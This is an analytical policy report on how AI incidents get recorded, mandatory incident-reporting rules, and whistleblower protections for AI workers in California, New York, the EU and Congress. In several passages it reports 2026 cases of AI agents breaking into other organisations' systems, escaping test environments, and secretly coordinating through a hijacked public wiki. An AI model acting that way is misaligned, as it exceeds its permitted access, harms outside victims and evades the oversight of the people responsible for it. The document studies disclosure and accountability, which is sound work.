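Failures are much easier to see when they affect someone outside the company. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests models for safety, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and interacted with its staff. Epoch AI published a report in mid-November, and the event became incident 1828. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved, so the public record of the failure won't count against any developer.

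Aviation offers a partial solution to the shortage of near-miss reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year and doesn't depend on press coverage. A similar system for AI would need people to check the reports. The SEC told GAO that two individuals sent it a combined total of more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024.

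### How unequal disclosure reverses a ranking

Two hypothetical AI developers are similar in size. Firm A has strict confidentiality agreements and few outside testers, while firm B lets its staff talk and publishes most of its failures.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents in a year | 100 | 50 |
| Share that surfaces | 30% | 80% |
| Incidents in the database | 30 | 40 |

Firm A has twice as many incidents as firm B, but the database shows 25% fewer for firm A. More than 40% of firm A's incidents would have to be reported for the database to rank the two firms correctly. A customer relying on the database would choose the less safe firm, and firm B's managers would learn that openness loses them business.

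Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose firm A drops its strictest clauses the next year, so 60% of its incidents surface. It also improves its testing, so incidents fall to 80. The database now shows 48 incidents instead of 30. A newspaper could accurately report a 60% rise in recorded failures even though actual failures fell by a fifth.

Nobody knows what share of a firm's incidents gets recorded. If it is between 20% and 90%, a firm with 30 records could have had 33 to 150 incidents, and a firm with 40 records could have had 44 to 200. These ranges overlap so much that ranking the two firms by record count is almost useless to a buyer.

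Statisticians sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists by comparing them. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 30 and 20 appear on both, the usual estimate of the total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every incident has a fair chance of appearing on each. A failure that everyone involved has promised not to discuss will probably be on neither, so comparing two databases built from news would underestimate the total.

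Real rankings have these problems and others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the SEC except Alphabet. But OpenAI and Google also have far more users than most AI companies and attract far more reporters. According to the study, databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A fair comparison would count incidents per user or per task and correct for differences in disclosure.

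*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses incident data to think about insurance, notes two opposite effects that distort incident totals over time. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while individual failures lose their news value as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, AI failures could be rising even when the number recorded in the AI Incident Database stays flat. The paper also notes that companies that invest more in finding violations report more of them, a bias that would remain even without NDAs.

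The databases are more reliable for showing that a kind of failure can happen than for showing how often it does. One well-documented case of an agent breaking into another company's systems shows that such break-ins are possible, even if many similar cases stay hidden.

### Mandatory reports and who may read them

Laws can require a company to report its own incidents, so that the record no longer depends on employees risking a lawsuit. The table compares four such requirements.

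| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An annual summary, anonymised and combined, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general right to read reports |
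| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Normally 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National market surveillance authority | No general right to read reports |
| US crash-reporting order, for automated driving and driver assistance | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for some others | NHTSA | Individual crash records, some with redactions |

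SB 53 has required developers to report incidents to California since January 2026. Each report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, which journalists can rarely see. But California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state may share them with lawmakers and other agencies, while researchers will have only the annual summary. That summary might show that developers reported six incidents without naming the developers, so researchers could not use it to correct a ranking of developers.

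The high threshold for a critical safety incident also excludes most failures. Even the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, because nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether a hacking test falls under the law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception. The law separately protects some employees who raise concerns, which could help the state discover incidents that a company did not report.

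Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A draft of the code quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* commits companies to report "the chain of events" behind an incident and to analyse its root cause, which is much more than a news article usually contains.

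Article 73's duty to report formally applies from August 2026, but it will have little to apply to in practice until the main rules on high-risk systems take effect. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the hospital's summariser counts as a medical device, most faults that injure patients would go through the separate reporting system for devices anyway.

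NHTSA's crash data is the most open of the four. Since 2021 the agency has published reports of individual crashes that name the company, but it lets companies claim three items as confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. For years Tesla had its narratives redacted, while Waymo left most of its narratives readable. A reader could see that a Tesla had crashed with its driver-assistance system in use, but not whether the software had missed a stopped lorry or the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

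Even this mandatory system misses failures that companies haven't noticed. NHTSA cautions that companies differ in how much data they receive from their cars. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will know of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how the public record of internal failures grew in 2026.

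| Incident | When the agents acted | How others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Entered its servers on 9 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | 7 days until the attack was public, 12 until its source was |
| German wiki hijacking | May and June | Outside researchers published their findings in early September | Roughly two to four months |
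| Australian Medicare breach | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | About three months |

Hugging Face was the first to reveal the breach of its own systems. When it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was also affected.

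OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, slightly later than the first entry. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

Fortune (2026) reports that on 5 August two OpenAI employees told a security conference in Las Vegas that the breach traced back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model. Outsiders therefore learned about the first stage about three months after it happened, and probably only because the last stage had hit another company.

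*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, an open website for programmers, that went undetected until late August. OpenAI first responded to the researchers' findings by saying it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026). A few days later, the company acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

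Accounts differ on how long OpenAI knew about the failure without disclosing it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported weeks, as did Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Nolan's later article on the dismissed researchers reported months. On either account, the failure belonged in an incident database, and OpenAI did not publish it until outsiders had.

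Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) outlines the third case. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The portal's operators had evidently not recognised the intruder. A victim can report a breach only if it notices it, and Hugging Face, a technology company, was unusually well placed to notice.

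Both large developers then published much more. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to an October report in Fortune. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Few of these cases would have reached a database through ordinary news coverage.

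These sudden disclosures make the record harder to interpret. Counting incidents by publication date shows a sharp rise in the autumn, although most of OpenAI's cases happened in the spring and early summer. Atherton's list for May to July contains only 11 entries under agents and cybersecurity, and he notes that several events from late July missed his cut-off. A developer that had similar failures and published none of them would now look safer than OpenAI.

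### Contractual silence and corporate silence

No source shows that a contract caused any of the three delays. OpenAI did not need permission to describe its own agents' behaviour, except for details that belonged to the organisations they had entered. In the first days after the Hugging Face breach, it had not worked out that it was responsible. Its silence about the wiki looks like a decision, or at least a failure to decide. The public facts about the Medicare breach don't show when OpenAI's staff first understood what had happened, so that delay could reflect ignorance, choice or both.

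Contracts could still have contributed, because OpenAI staff who knew about the wiki would normally have had a duty of confidentiality. Someone without that duty might have told a journalist in July. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly said that an agreement stopped them from revealing the hijacking. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring used an internal channel, and the reports don't suggest that they tried to go further.

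The closest link to a contract is the agreed scope of METR's investigation. That scope began on 26 June, so it left out most of the weeks when agents were editing the wiki. This does not show that METR knew about the wiki and had to keep quiet.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. Voiding every NDA at OpenAI would have let employees speak, but it would not have made the company publish anything or identify the attack sooner. A duty to report would apply to the company whatever its staff had signed, but only if the law covered the incident and the company had noticed it. If managers know about a failure but prefer not to classify it as an incident, an employee who is free to talk may be the only check.

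The causes would be easier to separate if incident reports stated when the company first detected the failure, when it understood the cause, when it told the people affected, and whether anyone had asked permission to tell outsiders. OpenAI's technical report gives the three dates for Hugging Face. The same dates for the wiki would show whether the company had stayed silent for weeks or months.

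## Whistleblower laws for AI workers, in force and proposed

Even if a court refuses to enforce a confidentiality clause, the person who broke it may still lose their job. An engineer who tells a regulator about the missing allergies therefore also needs a law against retaliation. California has one specifically for AI workers, the EU has extended its general whistleblower law to AI, and Congress is considering several bills. These laws and bills differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom, how they treat contracts that forbid reporting, and what a worker can recover after retaliation.

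### SB 53's terms

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to frontier developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. A firm that builds hospital software on another company's model would normally fall outside the law.

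The strongest protection is for a "covered employee". The Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that these incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, so a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which reading applies, so engineers may not know whether they qualify when they are deciding whether to report.

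SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that lawmakers cut protections for third-party evaluators at the last minute. A contractor who works full-time for one developer could still argue in court that they are an employee. That argument is unlikely to help METR's staff, because METR employs them.

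A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that a catastrophic risk creates. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Section 1107.2 excludes a fall in the value of equity from that damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

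- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The hospital fault does not meet this test however many patients it kills, because leaving out an allergy is not one of the three. Even if it were, 200 deaths in different hospitals over a year would probably not count as a single incident. LawAI notes that the wording also excludes a risk of 49 deaths, and a cyberattack of any size if a person directs it.

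Under California's AI law, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to deal with the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the state's or the federal one, though covered employees may use a hotline run by California's Attorney General.

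Large developers must also provide an internal channel that lets covered employees make reports anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least quarterly, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could have brought a complaint about weak monitoring to officers and directors above the managers responsible for the monitoring.

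SB 53 is stricter about contracts than most whistleblower laws. Section 1107.1 (text on FindLaw) forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents these disclosures. A developer can therefore break the law by getting a covered employee to sign a silencing clause, even if it never enforces the clause. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 works in much the same way, but the SEC actively looks for such clauses. Under SB 53, the person best placed to object is often an employee who has not yet suffered any loss and has little reason to sue.

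An employee who suffers retaliation can go to court. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation will frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend this relief, so a dismissed researcher might return to work long before the case ends. The judge can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

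Under California's SB 53, a lawsuit by the employee is a far more credible threat to a company that retaliates than a state penalty is. LawAI puts the maximum civil penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of the law. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of one year's total.

### How critics and defenders read it

Luskin argues that these limits make the law nearly unusable. She objects to the casualty threshold, the narrow definition of covered employees and the lack of any explicit right to back pay, reinstatement or damages. LawAI, however, treats the existing Labor Code remedies as applying to SB 53 reports. The statute does not list those remedies alongside the new rights, so Luskin is probably right that companies will litigate the point.

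Her claim that whistleblowers would need more than a good-faith belief is only partly right. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, a standard LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with older California law. Employees don't have to prove that a catastrophe is coming, but they do need reasonable grounds to expect harm on a particular scale. A security engineer may have excellent evidence that a model can escape its test environment without knowing whether it would then do $10 million or $2 billion of damage.

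Luskin also criticises SB 53 for permitting arbitration agreements. California probably had little choice, because federal arbitration law generally overrides state bans on them. A dismissed OpenAI researcher might therefore have to bring an SB 53 claim before a private arbitrator, and only Congress can reliably change that.

Defenders emphasise that SB 53 expanded what employees can report under the state's general whistleblower law. That law, Section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, even if SB 53's own whistleblower protections don't cover them. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework, make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, or hide a critical safety incident from the state.

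If a large developer's framework promises to monitor every internal test of its most capable models, and an engineer finds that the company monitors only half of those tests, the engineer can report the broken promise to the state under SB 53 without estimating how many people might die. This is probably the law's most useful protection, but it depends on companies making promises specific enough for employees to tell when they are broken.

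LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify a person who used the anonymous channel. Covered employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. A covered employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under that section if the company dismissed them.

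A report may also reach an office that has little power to act on it. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene against a catastrophic risk unless someone has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier lab doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents. The Attorney General's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

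### New York's general law and the RAISE Act

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives AI workers better protection in some ways, although it doesn't mention AI. The expanded version, which took effect in January 2022, protects current and former employees and individual independent contractors who report a suspected violation of law or an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to a single person can be enough.

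An engineer in New York could therefore report the missing allergies without identifying a broken law or predicting 50 casualties. The law protects reports to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. This is not required if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

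A worker who wins can obtain reinstatement, or future pay in its place, as well as lost wages and benefits and legal fees. The court can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. Section 740 also treats a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation. Unlike SB 53, it does not ban silencing clauses, so a worker sued by the company for breach of contract would have to rely mainly on the public-policy doctrine.

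The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it has no whistleblower section. It will still help whistleblowers indirectly, because section 740 already protects people who report violations of state law, and these will include violations of the RAISE Act. Someone who works for a New York contractor of a California developer may find it harder to establish which state's law applies.

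### The EU route and its start date

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. These protections took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language.

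For more than eight months, people could report to the AI Office, but the Directive did not yet protect them just because their report concerned the AI Act. To be protected, they had to show that it also concerned a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety, data protection or computer network security. Someone who reported in spring 2026 may have had confidentiality but only an uncertain claim to protection if their employer found out.

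The Directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects people who learn of a breach through work, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for their connection to the whistleblower. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect family members, although spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

A worker may report to the employer, a national authority or the AI Office. National authorities must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the employer then punishes the worker, the worker need only show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. National law determines the compensation, and the Directive overrides any contract that waives these rights.

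The AI Act's scope limits what people can report. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so a failure during internal testing of an unreleased model might break no rule. However, the duties for the most capable models include assessing and reducing serious risks, and lawyers could dispute where testing ends. For protection, a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the report concerned a covered breach.

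Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might report to the EU if they can't find an expert office at home. The AI Office could act on such a report if the model is on sale in Europe, but it could do much less for the person who sent it, because an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would struggle to get a European court to restore a job governed by California law. An employee in OpenAI's Dublin office would be in a much stronger position.

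### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers in the AI industry. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

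*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bill of the same name clause by clause. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a superior, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. They could not waive these rights by contract, including through an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute.

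A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. As in California, a worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. Workers would have to bring a claim within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years.

The bill may have its best chance of passing as part of a larger one. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues also write that the amendment extended protection to contractors, but according to Gitau and colleagues, the original bill already covered them.

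Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December. In November, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to keep it free of additions. He was objecting to export controls on AI chips, but if Congress drops unrelated provisions, the whistleblower amendment could easily go too.

The third proposal is part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft released on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft has its own whistleblower protections and shares the strengths of Grassley's bill "to an extent". The draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

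The freeze could take more from Californian workers than the new protections gave them. Even if SB 53's whistleblower section survived as ordinary employment law, suspending the state's safety rules would leave employees with fewer violations to report. A developer that ignored its own safety framework might no longer be breaking any state law. Ganz and Koch made a similar objection to an earlier proposed federal moratorium.

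In July lawmakers introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would provide for audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*) and set uniform national standards for incident reporting (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After the Hugging Face breach, one Democratic representative pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

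None of the three whistleblower proposals was law in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The table compares the main laws with the federal bill.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, section 740 | EU Directive and AI Act | Federal bill, S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees who handle critical safety risks; other employees for violations of law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees, former employees, independent contractors |
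| For reporting what? | Catastrophic risk or a violation of law | Violation of law or a substantial and specific danger | Breach of the AI Act or another listed EU law | Violation of federal law or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom? | Superiors and authorities | Supervisors and public bodies | Employer and authorities; the public in limited cases | Superiors, authorities, members of Congress |
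| What happens to a contrary contract? | The developer may not make or enforce it | No specific rule | It can't waive the worker's rights | It can't waive the worker's rights |
| What can the worker win? | Court orders, legal fees, other Labor Code remedies | Job, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Job, double back pay, compensation |

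### What counts as a "substantial and specific" danger

The phrase in Grassley's bill comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, and courts have had decades to interpret it. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and a busy road less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

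A general warning that advanced AI may one day harm people would probably fail this test. A report that forty hospitals use a version of a medical summariser that leaves out one allergy in 200 would very probably pass. It would describe a measurable likelihood of harm that could happen today and could be fatal, for example if the summariser left out a penicillin allergy.

Many serious AI warnings would fall between these examples. A researcher might know that a model has twice tried to leave its test environment, but not when it might succeed or what it would do outside. The danger is specific in that the researcher can name the model and the behaviour, but its likelihood and consequences are hard to estimate. The standard still suits such cases better than SB 53's threshold because it lets a judge weigh a small chance of a very large harm without requiring a particular number of casualties.

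Chambers spoke to the press, and the law for federal employees can protect such disclosures if no statute forbids them and the information is not classified. Grassley's bill would adopt the standard but would not protect an AI engineer who described the same danger to a reporter.

The bill also protects a worker who reports a danger only if the report is about a failure to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues consider this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employer could argue that a meeting or a minor software change was an appropriate response, so the worker had nothing protected to report. Removing the phrase would avoid a dispute in every case about the quality of the company's response. Giving a company a chance to fix a problem has some merit, but New York handles that better by requiring workers to notify their employer, with exceptions.

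### The proposed repairs

The federal bill would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report, but it would do nothing for people who stay quiet because of their NDA. Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill forbid any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports, whether or not the company enforces it.

To enforce such a ban, the paper proposes civil fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would deter even a rich developer. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation. But if a court treated each of 500 employment contracts as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be five times the company's annual revenue. Congress should add an overall cap to avoid years of litigation over what counts as one violation.

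A second proposed change would protect outside testers. A METR researcher who found that a developer had hidden bad test results would normally be METR's employee, not the developer's employee or independent contractor. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. This would cover retaliation by the developer even though the developer doesn't employ the researcher.

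Whistleblower protection has expanded in this way before. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to employees of subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that it also protected employees of contractors.

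The wording would probably cover an unpaid tester whom a developer invited to examine an unreleased model, but it would not clearly cover an academic who studies a public chatbot through an ordinary account. Sayidali and colleagues want protection for unpaid academics too, but whistleblower law suits them poorly because they have no job to lose and usually no inside information. A promise or rule that protects their accounts would help them more.

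The equity fix addresses the pressure that OpenAI's old exit agreements put on departing employees. It is unclear whether a court would include shares in a private company when awarding double back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite a California decision, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, which held that stock options were not wages. They also cite self-reported figures that put median engineering pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

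If half of that pay is equity, double back pay for one year is $557,000 when a court counts only cash and about $1.1 million when it also counts equity. Gitau and colleagues propose including equity in the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. The second change would have helped Kokotajlo more, since he expected to lose equity he had already earned. Neither change clearly covers exclusion from a tender offer, so the bill should mention that too.

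The remaining pressure is visa status, because many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. Someone on an H-1B, the most common kind, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. If a worker's family has already left the country, winning in court three years later does little to make up for it.

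Under the proposed amendment, withdrawing or failing to renew a visa petition because of a protected report would count as retaliation. If the worker made a credible case, the government would have to grant work permission and suspend removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint continued. The credibility test matters because some people might file weak complaints to stay longer. But without temporary protection, workers who risk removal would have less reason than others to trust the law.

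Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws, presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise, and make deliberate retaliation a crime. Their most controversial proposal would protect workers who go public if the company or the authorities failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting elsewhere would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. This is somewhat broader than the EU rule, because an unanswered complaint to the company could be enough to justify going public.

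### The two OpenAI employees under each law

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives a warning about weak monitoring. House Democrats cited that warning in October. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, reports that the executives prioritized the release date and that, according to the workers, the company added no security measures.

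OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees.

The table assumes that, after the executives replied, the employees took the same warning outside the company and OpenAI fired them. Their jobs and locations are not public, so it also assumes that each law applied to their employment. The last two rows further assume that Congress had already passed the bill.

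| Law | Regulator | Evaluator such as METR | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Probably, if weak monitoring broke the company's published framework; otherwise uncertain | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | No | No |
| EU, before 2 August 2026 | Only if the warning concerned another listed field, such as network security | Probably not | Only in exceptional cases |
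| EU, since 2 August 2026 | Probably, though the exclusion for testing creates doubt | Probably not | Only in exceptional cases |
| S. 1792 or the defence-bill amendment, if enacted | Probably | No | No |
| S. 1792 with the proposed repairs, if enacted | Yes, very probably | Open to argument | Probably |

In California, much would depend on what the two employees knew. A general complaint about monitoring might not amount to reasonable cause to expect a billion-dollar cyberattack. But *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Employees who knew about those escapes would have had a much better case, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the three ways a catastrophe can arise under SB 53. They would still have had to believe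 that the harm could reach the law's threshold, and the actual breach apparently fell far short of it.

It would have been easier to argue that OpenAI was breaking a published safety commitment. In an August letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. If that was true, and if OpenAI's framework promised otherwise, any employee could have reported this to the state as a suspected violation of law. California law probably protected the original emails on the same basis, because the employees sent them to their superiors.

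New York's law would have posed fewer problems for the employees, because the emails had already given their employer notice and they would not have needed to predict a particular amount of damage. OpenAI could have argued that a possible attack on another company's computers was not a danger to "public health or safety", but that argument seems weak because the models were good enough at hacking to threaten hospitals or power networks.

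Timing matters most in the EU, where the AI Act's whistleblower protection did not yet cover the employees because they gave their warning before August 2026. A report about network security might have qualified under the Directive's older list. The same report to the AI Office in December would have a firmer legal basis.

The executives' reported answer would have helped the employees under Grassley's bill. The bill's extra condition about an appropriate response usually hurts whistleblowers, but these employees had written evidence that the company had put the release date first. If the executives had promised a review and then done little, OpenAI would have had a better defence, though the models would have been no safer.

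Nearly every law would have left the employees unprotected if they had told an evaluator such as METR. METR might well have understood the technical problem faster than any regulator, but it is not a public authority, and under the laws in force it counts as a recipient of protected reports only if the company has appointed it as one. Even the proposed changes mostly protect evaluators who speak out, and would do little for employees who confide in them. The proposed rule on going public mentions the research community, so it might cover a private conversation with METR, but a court would have to read the word "public" unusually broadly.

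The EU rule would probably not have covered a newspaper interview before the breach either. An ignored internal warning is not enough by itself, so the employees would have had to go to an authority first, show an imminent or obvious danger, or explain why the authorities would not help. The repaired federal bill would have given the employees more protection, because the executives had already heard the concern and failed to act.

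The two employees apparently did talk to the Times, but only after the breach. The Times did not name them and reported that they were "not authorized to speak publicly". Anonymity was a more practical protection for them than any of these laws, as it is for most AI workers who go to the press.

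## Right-to-warn commitments by AI companies

Whistleblower law rarely protects AI workers who talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator, but a company can promise not to punish them. The right to warn is a proposed right for AI workers to raise risk concerns with boards, regulators, independent bodies and, as a last resort, the public. The name comes from the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024.

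### The four principles

Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Of those seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at the company he was listed under. All four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

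The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles, each of which would change a typical contract:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". It would have to delete or narrow its non-disparagement clause. Hindering is broader than cancelling, so the promise would arguably also stop the company from excluding a critic from a tender offer.
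2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The contract would have to allow reports to that organisation, and the company would have to build a channel whose anonymity outsiders can check.
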